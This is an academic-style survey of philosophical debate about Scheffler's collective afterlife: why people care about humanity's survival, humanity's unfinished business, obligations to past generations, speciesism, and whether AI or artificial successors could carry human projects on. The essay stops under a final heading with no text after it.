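In *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, Cholbi (2015) argues that people can have strong reasons to want humanity to continue even if they value things quite differently from how Scheffler describes. For each of the four features of valuing that Scheffler finds in our reactions to extinction, Cholbi describes someone who lacks it.

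A person who thinks that only experiences have value can still be distressed by what the last generation will go through and the good experiences they will miss by dying. A person who cares only about outcomes can want humanity to continue because she expects future lives to be good. Cholbi thinks most people would have to reason like the second person if they were deciding whether to keep a shrinking population going. They would want to know how well later generations would live, and few would bring people into miserable lives merely to preserve present values.

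Valuing something doesn't always involve wanting to preserve it. People can value childhood, for example, without wanting to remain children. Cholbi finds the reverse more plausible, that wanting to preserve something involves valuing it. But a person might want a tradition to continue only because its activities are good, and might not care that it connects her with the past. On the personalized relation to the future, Cholbi borrows the philosopher Galen Strawson's distinction between people who experience their lives as stories and "Episodic" people, who have little sense that the self they are now will be there in the future. An Episodic person has no life story for later generations to complete, but she can still hope that humanity lasts because more good would come of it.

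Cholbi weakens the evidence for Scheffler's explanation of why people want humanity to survive, though he says he isn't denying that they should want it. Scheffler seems to have retreated a little from that explanation in his reply to another commentator, Seana Shiffrin. But if people want humanity to continue only because it will produce more good, as Cholbi proposes, they lose that reason whenever they expect the future to be bad on balance, which he recognises. His appeal to the last generation's suffering is also less convincing once Scheffler adds robots to the scenario to look after them.

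Johansson (2015), in *The Importance of a Good Ending*, suggests that Scheffler underestimates how much a good ending matters in his asteroid example. If that is right, part of people's dismay may be about the way human history ends. The last generation would also have a project that no earlier generation could have had, which is to end that history well.

### Whether strangers matter more than loved ones

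Scheffler also claims that, in one respect, future strangers matter more to us than we and our loved ones do. Johnston objects in Boston Review that something can be necessary for valuing anything without being more important than what we value. Nobody could value anything if the Big Bang hadn't happened, but it would be absurd to say that the Big Bang matters more to a mother than her children do.

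Scheffler's reply to the dietary mineral example also applies here, and it shows that future people are more than a background condition. But it leaves open how much people care about future people compared with their own families, which is Johnston's question.

Johnston also complains that Scheffler has us imagine the end of humanity as a vivid catastrophe, but only infer our loved ones' deaths from the fact that everyone dies. To correct this, he imagines that everyone you care about is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. You can save them all to live out their normal lives, but if you do, a doomsday device will wipe out humanity after they have died. Many people would find that a much harder choice than Scheffler's comparison suggests.

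Johnston isn't satisfied with this version either, because future people would greatly outnumber anyone's family and friends, so even someone with only a little general benevolence might choose humanity. He therefore makes the person's own group a tribe of half the human race. The tribe is infertile, and destroying it now would allow the other half to restore the population and continue for a few more generations. He admits that he doesn't know what he would choose, and suspects that people would answer in whatever way made them look good. He thinks such imaginary cases stop being useful at this point.

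He has another explanation of why people take ordinary deaths more calmly than extinction. We love particular people knowing they are mortal and have already partly accepted that they will die, but we don't think of the species as having a familiar lifespan. Altshuler made the related point that people choose their own projects knowing that they will die.

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, argues that Scheffler's comparison between the ordinary world and an infertile one contains a logical mistake. Everyone now alive will die in both worlds, but new generations will follow only in the ordinary one, and people don't regard the ordinary case as a catastrophe. Scheffler attributes the whole difference to the missing generations. But the infertile world contains both losses, and their combination could be what makes it catastrophic.

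Hiller explains this with a traveller crossing a desert who has no water, only a dozen apples and a dozen oranges. Suppose having both kinds of fruit is worth 110 to her, having only one kind is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0, because she would die. If she loses the apples and then the oranges, the first loss is 10 and the second is 100, so the oranges look ten times as valuable. Losing the fruit in the opposite order would make the apples look ten times as valuable.

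A proper comparison would also include a world in which people now alive lived for as long as humanity was going to last, but nobody came after them. Hiller thinks there is some reason to believe that people would prefer that world to the present one, because they love particular living people and can't love particular people who don't yet exist, though he regards this as a question for social science. His argument and Johnston's address the ranking. Even if future people matter less to us than our families do, cancer research could still need future patients.

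### Altruism or self-concern

Scheffler took people's reactions to the prospect of humanity's end to show a limit to their egoism. Wolf and Frankfurt reply that the reactions could be entirely self-interested. If the end of humanity would leave me unable to care about anything, I have a selfish reason to hope it doesn't happen, just as I have one to hope I don't become depressed. Frankfurt allows that this shows a limit to individualism, because we need other people, but needing people is different from caring about them for their own sake. He also suggests that natural selection may have given us a wish for the species to continue.

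The two motives could lead to different behaviour. Johnston points out that a person who wants only to keep her own confidence may need humanity to last just a few generations after her. She could be content with a ruinous climate that arrived later. She would protect people in the distant future only if she also had some ordinary benevolence.

Scheffler answers that it doesn't matter much whether we call the motive "egoism". He thinks it would still be remarkable if people's ability to value anything depended so heavily on strangers who don't yet exist. Timmerman notes that Scheffler isn't using the word in the standard way and doesn't mean that the concern is selfless. That makes Scheffler's claim easier to defend but less surprising. Cholbi finds something "strangely egoistic" in wanting future generations to exist so that they can complete one's own life story, and he considers the Episodic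 person's hope at least as morally admirable.

Wolf and Frankfurt can't make full use of this objection while also holding that most projects would survive. I have a selfish reason to fear losing my ability to value things only if the end of humanity would take it away. So the more convincingly they show that people would recover, the less this kind of self-interest can explain.

### Which projects keep their worth

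The case is strongest for everyday pleasures and care for living people. Scheffler could withdraw his suggestion about meals and novels without changing what he says about medicine or institutions.

Art and scholarship made for people alive now, such as a play for this year's audience, would still reach them, but a dictionary for scholars in the next century would not reach its intended readers. Some people would still find compiling the dictionary satisfying, as Frankfurt can say, but they would have lost the reason for making it so thorough.

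The critics largely concede that projects whose value lies in distant results would lose that value. Frankfurt can defend the worth of the researcher's enjoyment of her work, but she still would not cure the patients she hoped to cure, and Timmerman advises her to do something else. Johnston, too, accepts that many long-term plans presuppose some kind of human future.

They have less to offer people who are trying to keep a tradition or a community alive. Alice's ice sculpture could be as good as ever even if sculpting were dying out, but someone who teaches an endangered language so that it will survive can't treat each lesson as complete in itself. She might still have good reasons to go on teaching, such as her pupils' enjoyment or the last old speakers' wish for somebody to talk to, but they wouldn't be the reason she started.

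## The case from unfinished work inherited from earlier generations

The language teacher also has a reason that comes from the past, since other people took trouble to pass the language on to her, and their effort ends if the language dies out with her pupils. Scheffler's argument starts from what the living need from later generations, but another version of the dependence claim starts from the work they inherited from earlier ones, which would remain unfinished if humanity ended now.

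Edmund Burke gave the idea its best-known form in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He called society "a partnership in all science", and in art and virtue. Because even many generations can't achieve its aims, he argued, the partners must include the dead and the unborn along with the living. He objected to treating a state like a partnership for trading pepper and coffee, which the partners can dissolve whenever they like.

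Burke's point about time is easy to accept, because nobody could have worked out how a living cell functions in a single lifetime. But he also claimed that the living have no right to break up the partnership, and he based this on a divine order that binds them whether they agree to it or not. A reader who doesn't share his theology can accept the point about time without the claim about authority. Burke was also writing about society and the state, so extending the partnership to the whole human species is a further step.

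The philosopher Jonathan Bennett took that step without the theology. In *On maximizing happiness*, Bennett (1978) did not think that the happiness of possible people was a reason to create them, but he still wanted humanity to continue. Jonathan Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, quotes Bennett's explanation that the human story has been exciting and includes "some long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete". Bennett hinted at a duty to finish "important business", but ultimately treated his attitude as a personal preference that others needn't share.

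### What counts as humanity's business

Knutzen asks whether Bennett's preference could be a reason for everyone. Many philosophers think extinction would be bad mainly because so many happy lives would never happen. That view assumes that adding happy people makes the world better, which others deny. If unfinished work matters in its own right, those who deny it still have a reason to hope that humanity goes on. Knutzen suspects that future happiness does matter, and he offers finishing such work as one reason among several.

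Knutzen's main example of humanity's business is science, which people are already engaged in and which has a goal they can get closer to, the systematic comprehension of nature. Art may be well worth continuing, but artists could never say that they had finished it. Picasso reportedly said, after seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux, that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Knutzen therefore distinguishes the value of keeping something going (perpetuation-value) from the value of getting closer to a goal (progress-value). He thinks Scheffler's account rests on perpetuation-value, because people who only want to preserve what they value could be content with a culture that never changed.

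A goal must also be worth reaching for some independent reason. A climber near the summit doesn't have a reason to go on just because going on would finish the climb. Similarly, having started a project doesn't by itself give humanity a reason to complete it.

Knutzen's other, more surprising condition rules out moral goals such as justice, which he thinks can't explain why humanity should continue. Feeding hungry people may be more urgent than launching another space probe, but hunger is a reason to feed whoever exists, not a reason to ensure that people exist. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to ensure that. The same reasoning seems to apply to the cancer researcher, since extinction would end cancer. If her work belongs to humanity's unfinished business, this must be mostly because she is trying to understand how cells go wrong, which extinction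 would not accomplish.

Older theories of historical progress often assumed that progress was guaranteed and that Europe led it. Knutzen rejects both assumptions. He also avoids treating humanity as a being with its own interests or assuming that history has a cosmic purpose. A runner can want her relay team to win without thinking the team is anything more than its members.

### Why finishing differs from making people better off

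A cure for cancer would make people better off, and so might most scientific progress. To separate the meaning of discoveries from their benefits, Knutzen supposes that later discoveries won't improve anyone's life. He thinks finding a single theory of all physical forces would still be meaningful.

Knutzen then compares two futures in which people are equally well off on average. In one, humanity lasts longer but its culture hardly develops. In the other, it reaches its full cultural potential but dies out sooner. The longer future contains more total happiness, yet the shorter one seems to have something in its favor, which Knutzen calls collective meaning. This isn't the sum of the meaning in individual lives, since people in a stagnant but pleasant civilization could all have friends, make art and enjoy thinking about quantum physics.

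Knutzen himself raises a serious worry about this. He imagines people all over the world holding up lights to form a beautiful pattern visible only from space, where nobody will ever be. Taking part does them no good, and the exercise would be pointless. A completed science might be equally pointless if it benefited no one. Knutzen answers that science is organized around a real value, that people find meaning in taking part, and that others can care about it and identify with it. This is a fair reply, but much of it depends on there being people who take part or care, so it is a weaker defense of a finished theory that nobody ever reads.

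On Knutzen's account, extinction is bad because it prevents further progress on projects already under way. If humanity had never started any, or had completed them all, its end would not be bad for this reason. He admits that this sounds implausible on its own, and relies on other explanations of why extinction would be bad in those cases.

### The study of cells

Knutzen uses the analogy of a relay race to explain why extinction would be bad, but it also connects extinction with the meaning of present work. The whole team wins a relay, even though only one runner crosses the finish line. He imagines a race that lasts several lifetimes, so many members of the winning team have died by the time it wins. The early runners can't know the result, but they can see their own laps as something that may help their team win.

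The study of cells has been a race of this kind. People first saw cells through microscopes in the seventeenth century, and biologists have since decoded the human genome and learned to edit genes. The cancer researcher has inherited all of this. Suppose that in another two hundred years somebody understands cells well enough to explain every cancer. She would share in that achievement, as would the people who ground the early lenses, but none of them would if humanity ended before then.

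But a biologist whose science stops early has still found something out, unlike a relay runner whose team drops out on the third lap. Knutzen counts progress towards a goal as valuable. Extinction would deprive the biologist of her share in the final success, but it can't undo the progress already made. So his account supports the dependence claim only in part, and supports it best for work that is of little use until someone completes it, such as the first third of a long proof.

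Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard also write about unfinished business, but as a debt to particular people. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), they argue that bringing about humanity's extinction would wrong the people who sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, by making those sacrifices less worthwhile. They are responding to the view that extinction would be acceptable if everyone agreed to bring it about, because it would wrong nobody.

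In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard set out the principle behind this. Suppose someone makes a great sacrifice that duty doesn't require, reasonably judging that it will allow another person to achieve a greater good. The beneficiary wrongs the person who made the sacrifice if he fails to promote that good. In their main example, Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger who will die without it. The donation shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later.

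Most biologists have not made sacrifices like Michael's. They earned salaries, and many presumably enjoyed the work. The principle fits some research patients better. A dying woman might volunteer to test a toxic drug that she knows can't help her, so that doctors can learn from the results. If later people deliberately threw the results away, they would waste her sacrifice and, on this view, wrong her.

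If humanity became infertile through nobody's fault, the volunteer's sacrifice would still have achieved less than it could have. Kaczmarek and Beard think that how worthwhile a sacrifice is depends partly on what its beneficiaries do with it afterwards. This matters for the dependence claim because if the worth of her sacrifice can change after her death, so can the worth of sacrifices that people make today.

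### Whether the dead have claims

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns criticized the argument in her paper *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). According to Kaczmarek and Beard's reply, she holds that people can betray a trust only if they agreed to it, and nobody living has agreed to anything with their distant ancestors. She imagines someone who gives her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will save it for their children's education. If the neighbours spend it on a new kitchen, they may disappoint her, but they don't betray her.

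Kaczmarek and Beard think the neighbours betray the giver, though possibly with good enough justification. She trusted them to do what they ought to with the money, and that kind of trust doesn't need an agreement.

But neither example is about the dead. Michael presumably outlives Jeff and can resent what he did. The comparison would be closer if Michael had died on the operating table. Many people would still think badly of Jeff's drinking, but it is less clear whether Jeff would be wronging Michael or only showing carelessness with a gift.

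Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes people benefit from being brought into existence. Kaczmarek and Beard accept the assumption and point out that we are grateful to those who prevented a nuclear war during the Cold War, even though many of us would never have been born if it had happened and so can't say it would have left us worse off.

Knutzen doubts that the dead give us reasons to avoid extinction, but his argument doesn't depend on their doing so. If understanding cells is worthwhile, it is worthwhile no matter who started the work. Toby Handfield departs further from Burke, arguing that the main reasons for prolonging the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations, who will be alive at the time and able to make claims of their own.

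### Projects that deserve to end

People have also made great sacrifices for conquest and religious persecution, often with posterity in mind, and their descendants shouldn't complete those projects. Burke's version has the most trouble with these cases, since he thought only extreme necessity could justify a break with the inherited order. Knutzen can say that the goals were worthless. Kaczmarek and Beard say that people who leave unfinished business should expect their heirs to respond to moral reasons, not to the wishes of the dead. So if the volunteer's drug turned out to be useless, doctors would not let her down by abandoning it. Heirs also don't have to make a greater sacrifice than the original one.

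These replies are sensible, but they make it harder to see what inheritance adds. If people should continue only work that is worth doing, perhaps its worth is the whole reason to continue, and it doesn't matter that somebody else began it.

Masny (2025) makes a version of this point against Knutzen in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*. He takes collective meaning to work like individual meaning, which on Susan Wolf's account comes from active engagement in worthwhile projects. The Blob, Wolf's example of a person who drifts passively through life, has a reason to take up such a project. Masny argues that a humanity that had never begun science or art would likewise have a reason to begin, and therefore a reason to avoid extinction, even though it would have no unfinished work.

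Masny also denies that the reasons would run out once science was complete. Finishing the Sagrada Família, a Barcelona church begun more than 140 years ago, would complete one building, but people would still have reason to make art. Upholding decent treatment of others also takes continual effort. Knutzen had left such projects out of his explanation, and Masny sees no good reason to exclude them if collective meaning resembles meaning in a single life.

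If Masny is right, completion is only one source of collective meaning, and humanity could have a reason to continue even if it had inherited nothing. Inheritance still matters to individuals. The cancer researcher got her methods and most of her questions from other people, and without them she would have no such project to lose.

### Whether humanity has any shared business

An anonymous reviewer asked Knutzen whose business is supposed to be unfinished. For much of its history, science belonged to privileged classes in a few cultures, and scientists sometimes harmed other people's projects in pursuing it. Someone whose community lost its land to a research station might not regard astronomy as her business.

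Knutzen replies that "humanity's business" is only a convenient label for all human projects of the right kind. In his view, a project doesn't have to be universal for its loss to be part of what makes extinction bad. He also thinks science has unusually wide appeal. He treats conflicts between valuable projects as a separate problem of justice.

This works well enough for extinction, which would end everybody's projects at once, but it would be a poor basis for telling people that they must support a particular project for humanity's sake. The dependence claim doesn't require such a duty. The cancer researcher has already joined the work, and its future can affect the meaning of what she does even if most people never think about cells.

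### Work that AI systems finish

Knutzen says that future human beings will continue the work they inherit. If AI systems instead took over the study of cells and completed it in ten years, with hardly any human involvement, would humanity have finished its work?

There is a good case for saying no. A relay team doesn't win if a motorcycle carries its baton over the line. Science also aims to comprehend nature, and a theory that no human understands would not give humanity that comprehension. If humanity survived but was sidelined, people could perhaps come to understand the theory by studying it, but they would be learning it rather than discovering it. Masny's account supports the same answer. He imagines science being completed in fifty years in one future and in five thousand in another, and judges them about equally meaningful, but only because billions of people are just as engaged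 in both. That condition would fail if AI systems did nearly all the work. On Wolf's view, people who merely admire a worthwhile project don't get meaning from it.

However, the motorcycle breaks the rules of relay racing, whereas science has no rule about who may take part. Biologists already depend on instruments and software and still get credit for what they discover. The AI systems would also build on centuries of human findings. Knutzen himself thinks it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care mostly about our own contribution to humanity's future achievements. A person who simply wants someone to understand cells could be satisfied even if AI replaced human biologists.

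Much of this case depends on who belongs to the team. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that what we mean by humanity depends on what we value about humans. Someone who mainly values our ability to inquire into nature might accept an artificial inquirer as a member, while someone who values a particular human way of life would not.

Kaczmarek and Beard's volunteer took the drug to help later patients, so in her case it matters more who benefits from the research than who finishes it. If AI systems find a cure and patients receive it, her sacrifice will be as worthwhile as if human doctors had found it, and probably sooner. If AI systems replaced humanity, there would be no human patients, so even a perfect theory of cancer would not do the good she had in mind.

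The case for saying no is more convincing for people born after AI systems have taken over, who would have had no part in the work. The researcher has already done her part. If the systems use her results, she has helped bring about the final understanding, much as the lens grinders did. If they work everything out from scratch, she would have no share in it, but the same would be true if a human rival did that.

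## The case that only human successors will do

Some philosophers think it matters that a human rival who made the researcher's contribution unnecessary would still be a human being. On their view, people want someone to finish the work, but they also want human beings to be there in the future. An AI civilization could not satisfy that second wish, however good its science was.

For most of his first lecture, Scheffler treats the survival of human beings and of persons as the same thing. He separates them only in his footnote about a new species of nonhuman persons. If news of its arrival fully restored people's confidence in their activities, perhaps they had cared all along about persons, or about persons who shared their values. If it didn't, perhaps they had cared about human beings in particular.

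Scheffler thinks people want humanity to survive partly, but not only, because they hope later generations will share their most important values. People know that human values will change in ways they can't predict and wouldn't always welcome, and they still want there to be human beings. A medieval monk might have been dismayed by a secular Europe, but he probably wouldn't have preferred an empty one. But Scheffler needs to compare the secular Europe with one full of devout nonhuman monks, and it is harder to say which of those the monk would have preferred.

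Scheffler also says that a lot would depend on what the new species was like and how its history related to ours. The species in his example seems to have no connection to human history. People build AI systems and train them largely on human writing, so his doubts about the new species don't automatically apply to replacement by AI.

### A place in the future

Scheffler doubts that the new species would give people a personalized relation to the future. He arrives at the idea of such a relation by asking why most people hope that some of those they love will outlive them. They don't want their loved ones to die young, and they want to be spared the grief, but Scheffler thinks they also hope for this because of how it lets them see the future. When someone dies before her friends and family, her death interrupts relationships that would otherwise have continued. While she is alive, she can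 picture the future by imagining that she resumes them. The future then seems more like "a party one had to leave early" than a room full of strangers.

She doesn't have to believe she will be at the party. One could still object that her comfort is irrational, because everyone who remembers her will soon be dead too. Scheffler replies that people who take such comfort make no error of reasoning and rely on no false belief.

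Friends and children extend this relation by only a generation or two, but groups can extend it much further. A person may want her nation or community to survive even though she has never met most of its members and they won't remember her. Scheffler says the group's survival lets her think that she would still be socially at home if she somehow lived on. For example, the teacher of an endangered language could imagine coming back in two hundred years and finding people to talk to.

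Plausibly, a species nobody had ever lived with could not offer this, but neither could many human beings. The teacher might feel more lost in a human city a thousand years from now, where nobody had heard of her language, than among AI systems that spoke it and knew the local songs. Scheffler himself says that the wish for a personalized relation seems to require particular people, groups or traditions. If he is right, being human is not enough to make future people feel like company. An AI system that had worked with the cancer researcher for twenty years might remember her better than any human stranger would.

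The personalized relation also can't explain every project's need for a future. Scheffler chose cancer research as an example partly because it doesn't depend on loyalty to particular people or groups. The researcher doesn't need to feel at home among the patients who will receive the cure. A future in which she had no place might seem bleak to her, but it would not make her work pointless.

### Attachment to humanity

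Scheffler returned to the subject in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018). Many philosophers who write about future generations start from beneficence, the general aim of making people's lives go well, and look for a principle that ranks possible populations from better to worse. Scheffler thinks this approach misrepresents why people care about those who will come after them, and he offers four other kinds of reason for caring.

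Reasons of interest come from his earlier argument that people can live valuable lives only if others will follow them. Reasons of love come from people's love of humanity, and reasons of valuation from their wish to sustain the things they value, such as music or science. Reasons of reciprocity arise because later generations need us in order to exist and inherit a decent world, and we need them if our activities are to keep their value.

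All four kinds of reason depend on values and attachments that people already have. Here Scheffler draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist and called it small-c conservatism. Cohen compared two ways of increasing the value in the world. People could add something worth 5 units without destroying anything of value, or they could add something worth 10 units but have to destroy something worth 5 to get it. The total rises by 5 either way, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer one to the other. Cohen thought people had a reason to prefer the first, because it doesn't destroy anything valuable.

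Scheffler explains this bias through his account of valuing. Someone who values an antique rug her family has owned for generations has reasons to look after it that she doesn't have for other rugs, even if they are just as fine. Valuing something in this way involves attachment, and people can't become attached to what has never existed. Nobody can be as attached to a friend she hasn't met yet as to the friends she has. Scheffler sees nothing irrational in favouring what already exists, because he can't see what the alternative would be.

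The same reasoning gives people grounds to refuse to replace humanity with something equally good. Suppose an AI civilization would contain as much knowledge, beauty and happiness as a human one. Someone who cared only about the amount of good in the future would lose nothing if it replaced humanity, but someone attached to humanity would lose what she was attached to, much as the family would if a dealer took their rug and left an equally fine one in its place. A better AI civilization might outweigh this loss but wouldn't remove it. Scheffler allows that other reasons can be stronger than reasons of attachment.

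If people can't be attached to future AI systems because those systems don't exist yet, they can't be attached to their own great-great-grandchildren either. Scheffler answers that people are attached to humanity, which does exist and can last only if new people are born. For him, wanting humanity to continue includes wanting its customs and values to keep changing, because human beings are inventive.

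Greaves, in *Book review of Scheffler's "Why worry about future generations?"* (*Ethics*), doubts that the four kinds of reason amount to an alternative to the utilitarian account. She says Scheffler's account is in one clear sense descriptive, because he points out that future generations already matter to us, whereas utilitarians argue that they should. She also thinks he exaggerates what is wrong with the utilitarian account, which can give people moral reasons to protect future generations without implying that they have a duty to do so.

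Greaves criticises reasons of interest most strongly. On a natural reading, they are selfish, and she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to give much weight to how someone feels about her own life as she hangs out the laundry when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler rejects the selfish reading and says we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they matter to us. Greaves replies that reasons of interest then add nothing to the other reasons for caring about future people. On her account, future generations matter, reasonably decent people recognise this, and so they come to love humanity and value what would make future lives good.

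This disagreement wasn't about replacement, but it affects how bad replacement would be. If people should love humanity because future lives will be good, they seem to have the same reason to care about equally good artificial lives. If love of humanity is a reason of its own, replacement takes away what people love, however well the successors live. Greaves's explanation doesn't fit love in general very well. Parents don't usually love a child because of how much good the child's life contains, and they wouldn't exchange the child for a happier one. But she is right that describing people's love doesn't show that it is justified.

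Even a justified attachment shows only that replacement would be a loss, not that it would make present projects pointless. The family in the example would miss their old rug but would still have something warm underfoot. Similarly, the cancer researcher could grieve for humanity and still be glad that somebody would go on studying cells. The language teacher would have less to be glad about, because she was trying to keep a particular community alive.

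### Loyalty to one's own kind

Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, argued in *The Human Prejudice* that people can favour human beings without any deeper justification. He was replying to critics of "speciesism", such as Peter Singer, who regard this preference as a prejudice like racism. Williams thought some critics assumed that anyone who puts human beings first must believe they have a special importance in the universe as a whole. He answered that the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important, and that the preference need only express that human beings matter more to us.

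Williams also imagined aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they intend to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate on principle, while others would resist in the name of defending humanity. Williams compared the resisters to a people defending its identity against a group that wants to absorb it. In his view, they would be appealing to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea that people already have. People rarely need to put it into words, because no other creature on earth can make the same appeal for its own species.

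Williams's aliens leave human beings alive, so his example is closer to sidelined survival than to replacement. It shows that resisting them would make sense, but not that it would be right. Williams accepted that people can argue about the merits of loyalty to a group. Elsewhere in *The Human Prejudice*, he allowed that we might one day meet creatures whose point of view on our activities we could respect. If so, a nonhuman audience might matter to some degree.

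*Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), an article about aliens and animal experiments from Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research, repeats the question Williams thought would remain if aliens attacked us: "Which side are you on?" That question is easy to answer in a war, but it is less useful if the last human beings die of old age and AI systems carry on, because there might be nobody to fight.

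In recent online debate about AI, a writer who opposes replacement defends a similar loyalty. She grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological human beings. But she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and she wouldn't sterilize her family to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She could understand someone who thought humanity's end was inevitable and was glad that AI systems would at least remain, but she objects to choosing that outcome because the AI systems would be superior.

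She says biology has hardwired this preference in her. Another participant replied that he has a hardwired wish to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to keep in check. He is right that a preference isn't justified merely because it is natural, but his example doesn't show that people should keep loyalty to their family or species in check.

### Whether the preference is a prejudice

Williams saw a difference between favouring human beings and favouring one race. Racists who have had to defend themselves have rarely relied on race alone. They have usually made false claims about intelligence or character. People who favour human beings often say only "it's a human being", and they don't seem to be hiding a worse reason.

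The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that this difference is accidental, since a racist could appeal to race alone in the same way. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams, arguing that he was describing how these attitudes have worked, and that something can be deeply important to people even if it might have been otherwise. Grau adds that a person who values rationality or sentience, but not humanity as such, has no firmer foundation for her values, because in both cases people can say only that these things matter to them.

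That may put the two sides on an equal footing, but it justifies neither. Hettinger, in his teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, asks why partiality to our own species would need no justification, when some group loyalties are acceptable and others aren't. He also points out that people who deny that humans matter more are themselves judging from a human point of view. So the dispute is still open even if the universe has no point of view.

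Hettinger suggests that relationships may justify some kinds of partiality, which seems promising. A woman might find the future bleak unless her Basque-speaking community survived, and a man might find it bleak unless future people were white. The woman is attached to a language and a way of living she shares with others, whereas the man shares no particular way of living with most white people. It is hard to explain his wish without supposing that he thinks less of everyone else.

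Someone who wants human successors can be like the woman. She doesn't have to believe that AI systems matter less than people do, or that anyone may mistreat them. Grau similarly says that being human can count morally even though some nonhuman animals might, in certain circumstances, have an equal or higher status. But the charge of prejudice is harder to answer if she can say only that the successors wouldn't be human, and can't say what she would miss. She might miss human biology, human descent or a shared form of life, and successors could have some of these without the others.

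### Biology, descent and a shared form of life

In the biological sense, human successors are members of *Homo sapiens*. This plainly matters to the cancer researcher, who is trying to help people with human bodies. It is less clear why a composer or a physicist would care about their successors' species. In a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher describes Scheffler's collective afterlife as the continued existence of "beings like us", a phrase that doesn't settle whether they must belong to our species. Suppose machines on a distant planet grew infants from frozen human embryos and taught them nothing about what people on Earth had made or discovered. These infants would be human successors in the biological sense, but their existence might console the composer less than that of artificial musicians who still played her work.

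Descent means belonging to a chain in which each generation comes from the one before. Scheffler relies on this idea when he says that people want the chain of generations to continue. It also matters to the writer who objected to replacement by AI, who would accept very gradual changes in human beings if each generation endorsed the next. As an example of what she rejects, she imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat until the llamas become intelligent and morally good. The llamas then peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She might even accept a break in biology that kept the chain of descent intact, such as faithful computer simulations of herself and her family whose descendants would later repopulate the earth.

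AI systems are a difficult case for this view. They would come from us in some sense, but the llamas also came from the chimpanzees who bred them. Perhaps AI systems would count as descendants only if people had raised them somewhat like children and were content to have them as successors.

A shared form of life includes being born, depending on others as a child, growing old and dying, along with the customs people have built around these events. *The Human Prejudice* describes human values as values that express our humanity, so they are more than things people happen to approve of. An AI successor could agree that lullabies are valuable without ever having a baby to sing to. It might share our opinions about what is worthwhile but not the life in which those things have their use. But aliens who raised children, aged and buried their dead might share much of that life without being related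 to us.

In *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, Blumenthal-Barby asked how far successors could depart from humanity and still console us. She noted that Scheffler doesn't think caregiver robots would be enough. But those robots would only nurse the last generation, so we can't infer much from his view of them about artificial successors that could do research or make music.

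In later work, Blumenthal-Barby considers three views of what kind of collective afterlife matters. The first is that our successors must be human. The second is that they must recognise our existence, our reasons and values, and our contributions. The third is that they must value similar things to us. She argues against the first and for the other two. She also disagrees with Scheffler about why the collective afterlife matters. She thinks its importance has more to do with coming to terms with death and seeing our lives as meaningful than with whether our activities are valuable.

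Her requirement of recognition keeps much of the appeal of Scheffler's image of the party, because the remaining guests would at least know that somebody had left. It would exclude the people raised from embryos on the distant planet, even though they are human. It may be too strict if successors have to know about us as individuals. Biologists have forgotten most of the people who ground the early lenses, but the lenses are no less useful for that. A looser version would require only that successors know that people like us existed and that they owe us some of what they have.

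If successors must have values similar to ours, it is still unclear how similar. Scheffler thinks people want humanity to continue even though its values will change, but they may tolerate less change in anyone else. A composer might be sad to learn that her great-grandchildren would find her music dull, but still be glad that they would exist. If artificial successors found it dull, she might see no reason to be glad about them. For someone who reacts this way, descent matters as well as recognition and shared values.

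## The case that AI successors could carry human projects on

Other philosophers think neither species nor descent matters as long as our successors are enough like us. Danaher (2018), in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that people could make their own lives more meaningful by building such successors. He uses "artificial offspring" to mean beings with a mixture of human and nonhuman qualities that humans or our machines make. They needn't start out as children or have parents. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, who builds himself a daughter.

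Danaher's argument has five steps:

1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives and helps to sustain it.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support whatever gives our lives value and meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely than having biological offspring to ensure a collective afterlife that can sustain meaning and value.
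5. So we have reason to pursue the creation of artificial offspring.

Danaher takes the first premise from Scheffler and doesn't defend it at length. He admits that readers who don't share Scheffler's reactions to the end of humanity will probably find the rest of the argument weak. The conclusion gives people a reason only to the extent that they want more meaningful lives, and Danaher allows that moral obligations could outweigh it. His argument is about how the prospect of artificial offspring affects people alive now, not whether artificial lives would make the future better.

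If artificial successors could sustain meaning as well as human ones, a physicist's work today would not become pointless merely because future physicists were machines. Danaher isn't defending replacement, since he doesn't ask people to stop having children and thinks human and artificial successors could exist side by side.

### What successors would have to be like

Danaher defines the collective afterlife as the continued existence of "human-like beings" after one's death, on earth or elsewhere in the natural universe, in conditions roughly like our own. These beings would perceive and think about the world much as we do, care about similar things, and be willing to preserve our knowledge, art and traditions and build on them. Danaher leaves open how many of our values they must share. In a footnote he adds that their abilities should lie within the normal human range or slightly beyond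 it, because drastically different beings might no longer care about our projects.

Danaher defends replacing the human beings in Scheffler's argument with human-like beings by appealing to the infertility scenario. He thinks people's dismay in that scenario is more plausibly about losing a way of living than about losing *Homo sapiens*. But the scenario removes human genes and human ways of living at the same time, so we can't use it to determine which of them people would miss.

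Danaher also thinks the best collective afterlives would continue projects of real value, such as science, art and the relief of suffering, and would be hard to destroy. He wants hardier successors partly because of Johnston's objection that Scheffler makes each generation's meaning depend on an endless series of later ones.

### Whether hardier successors would be better

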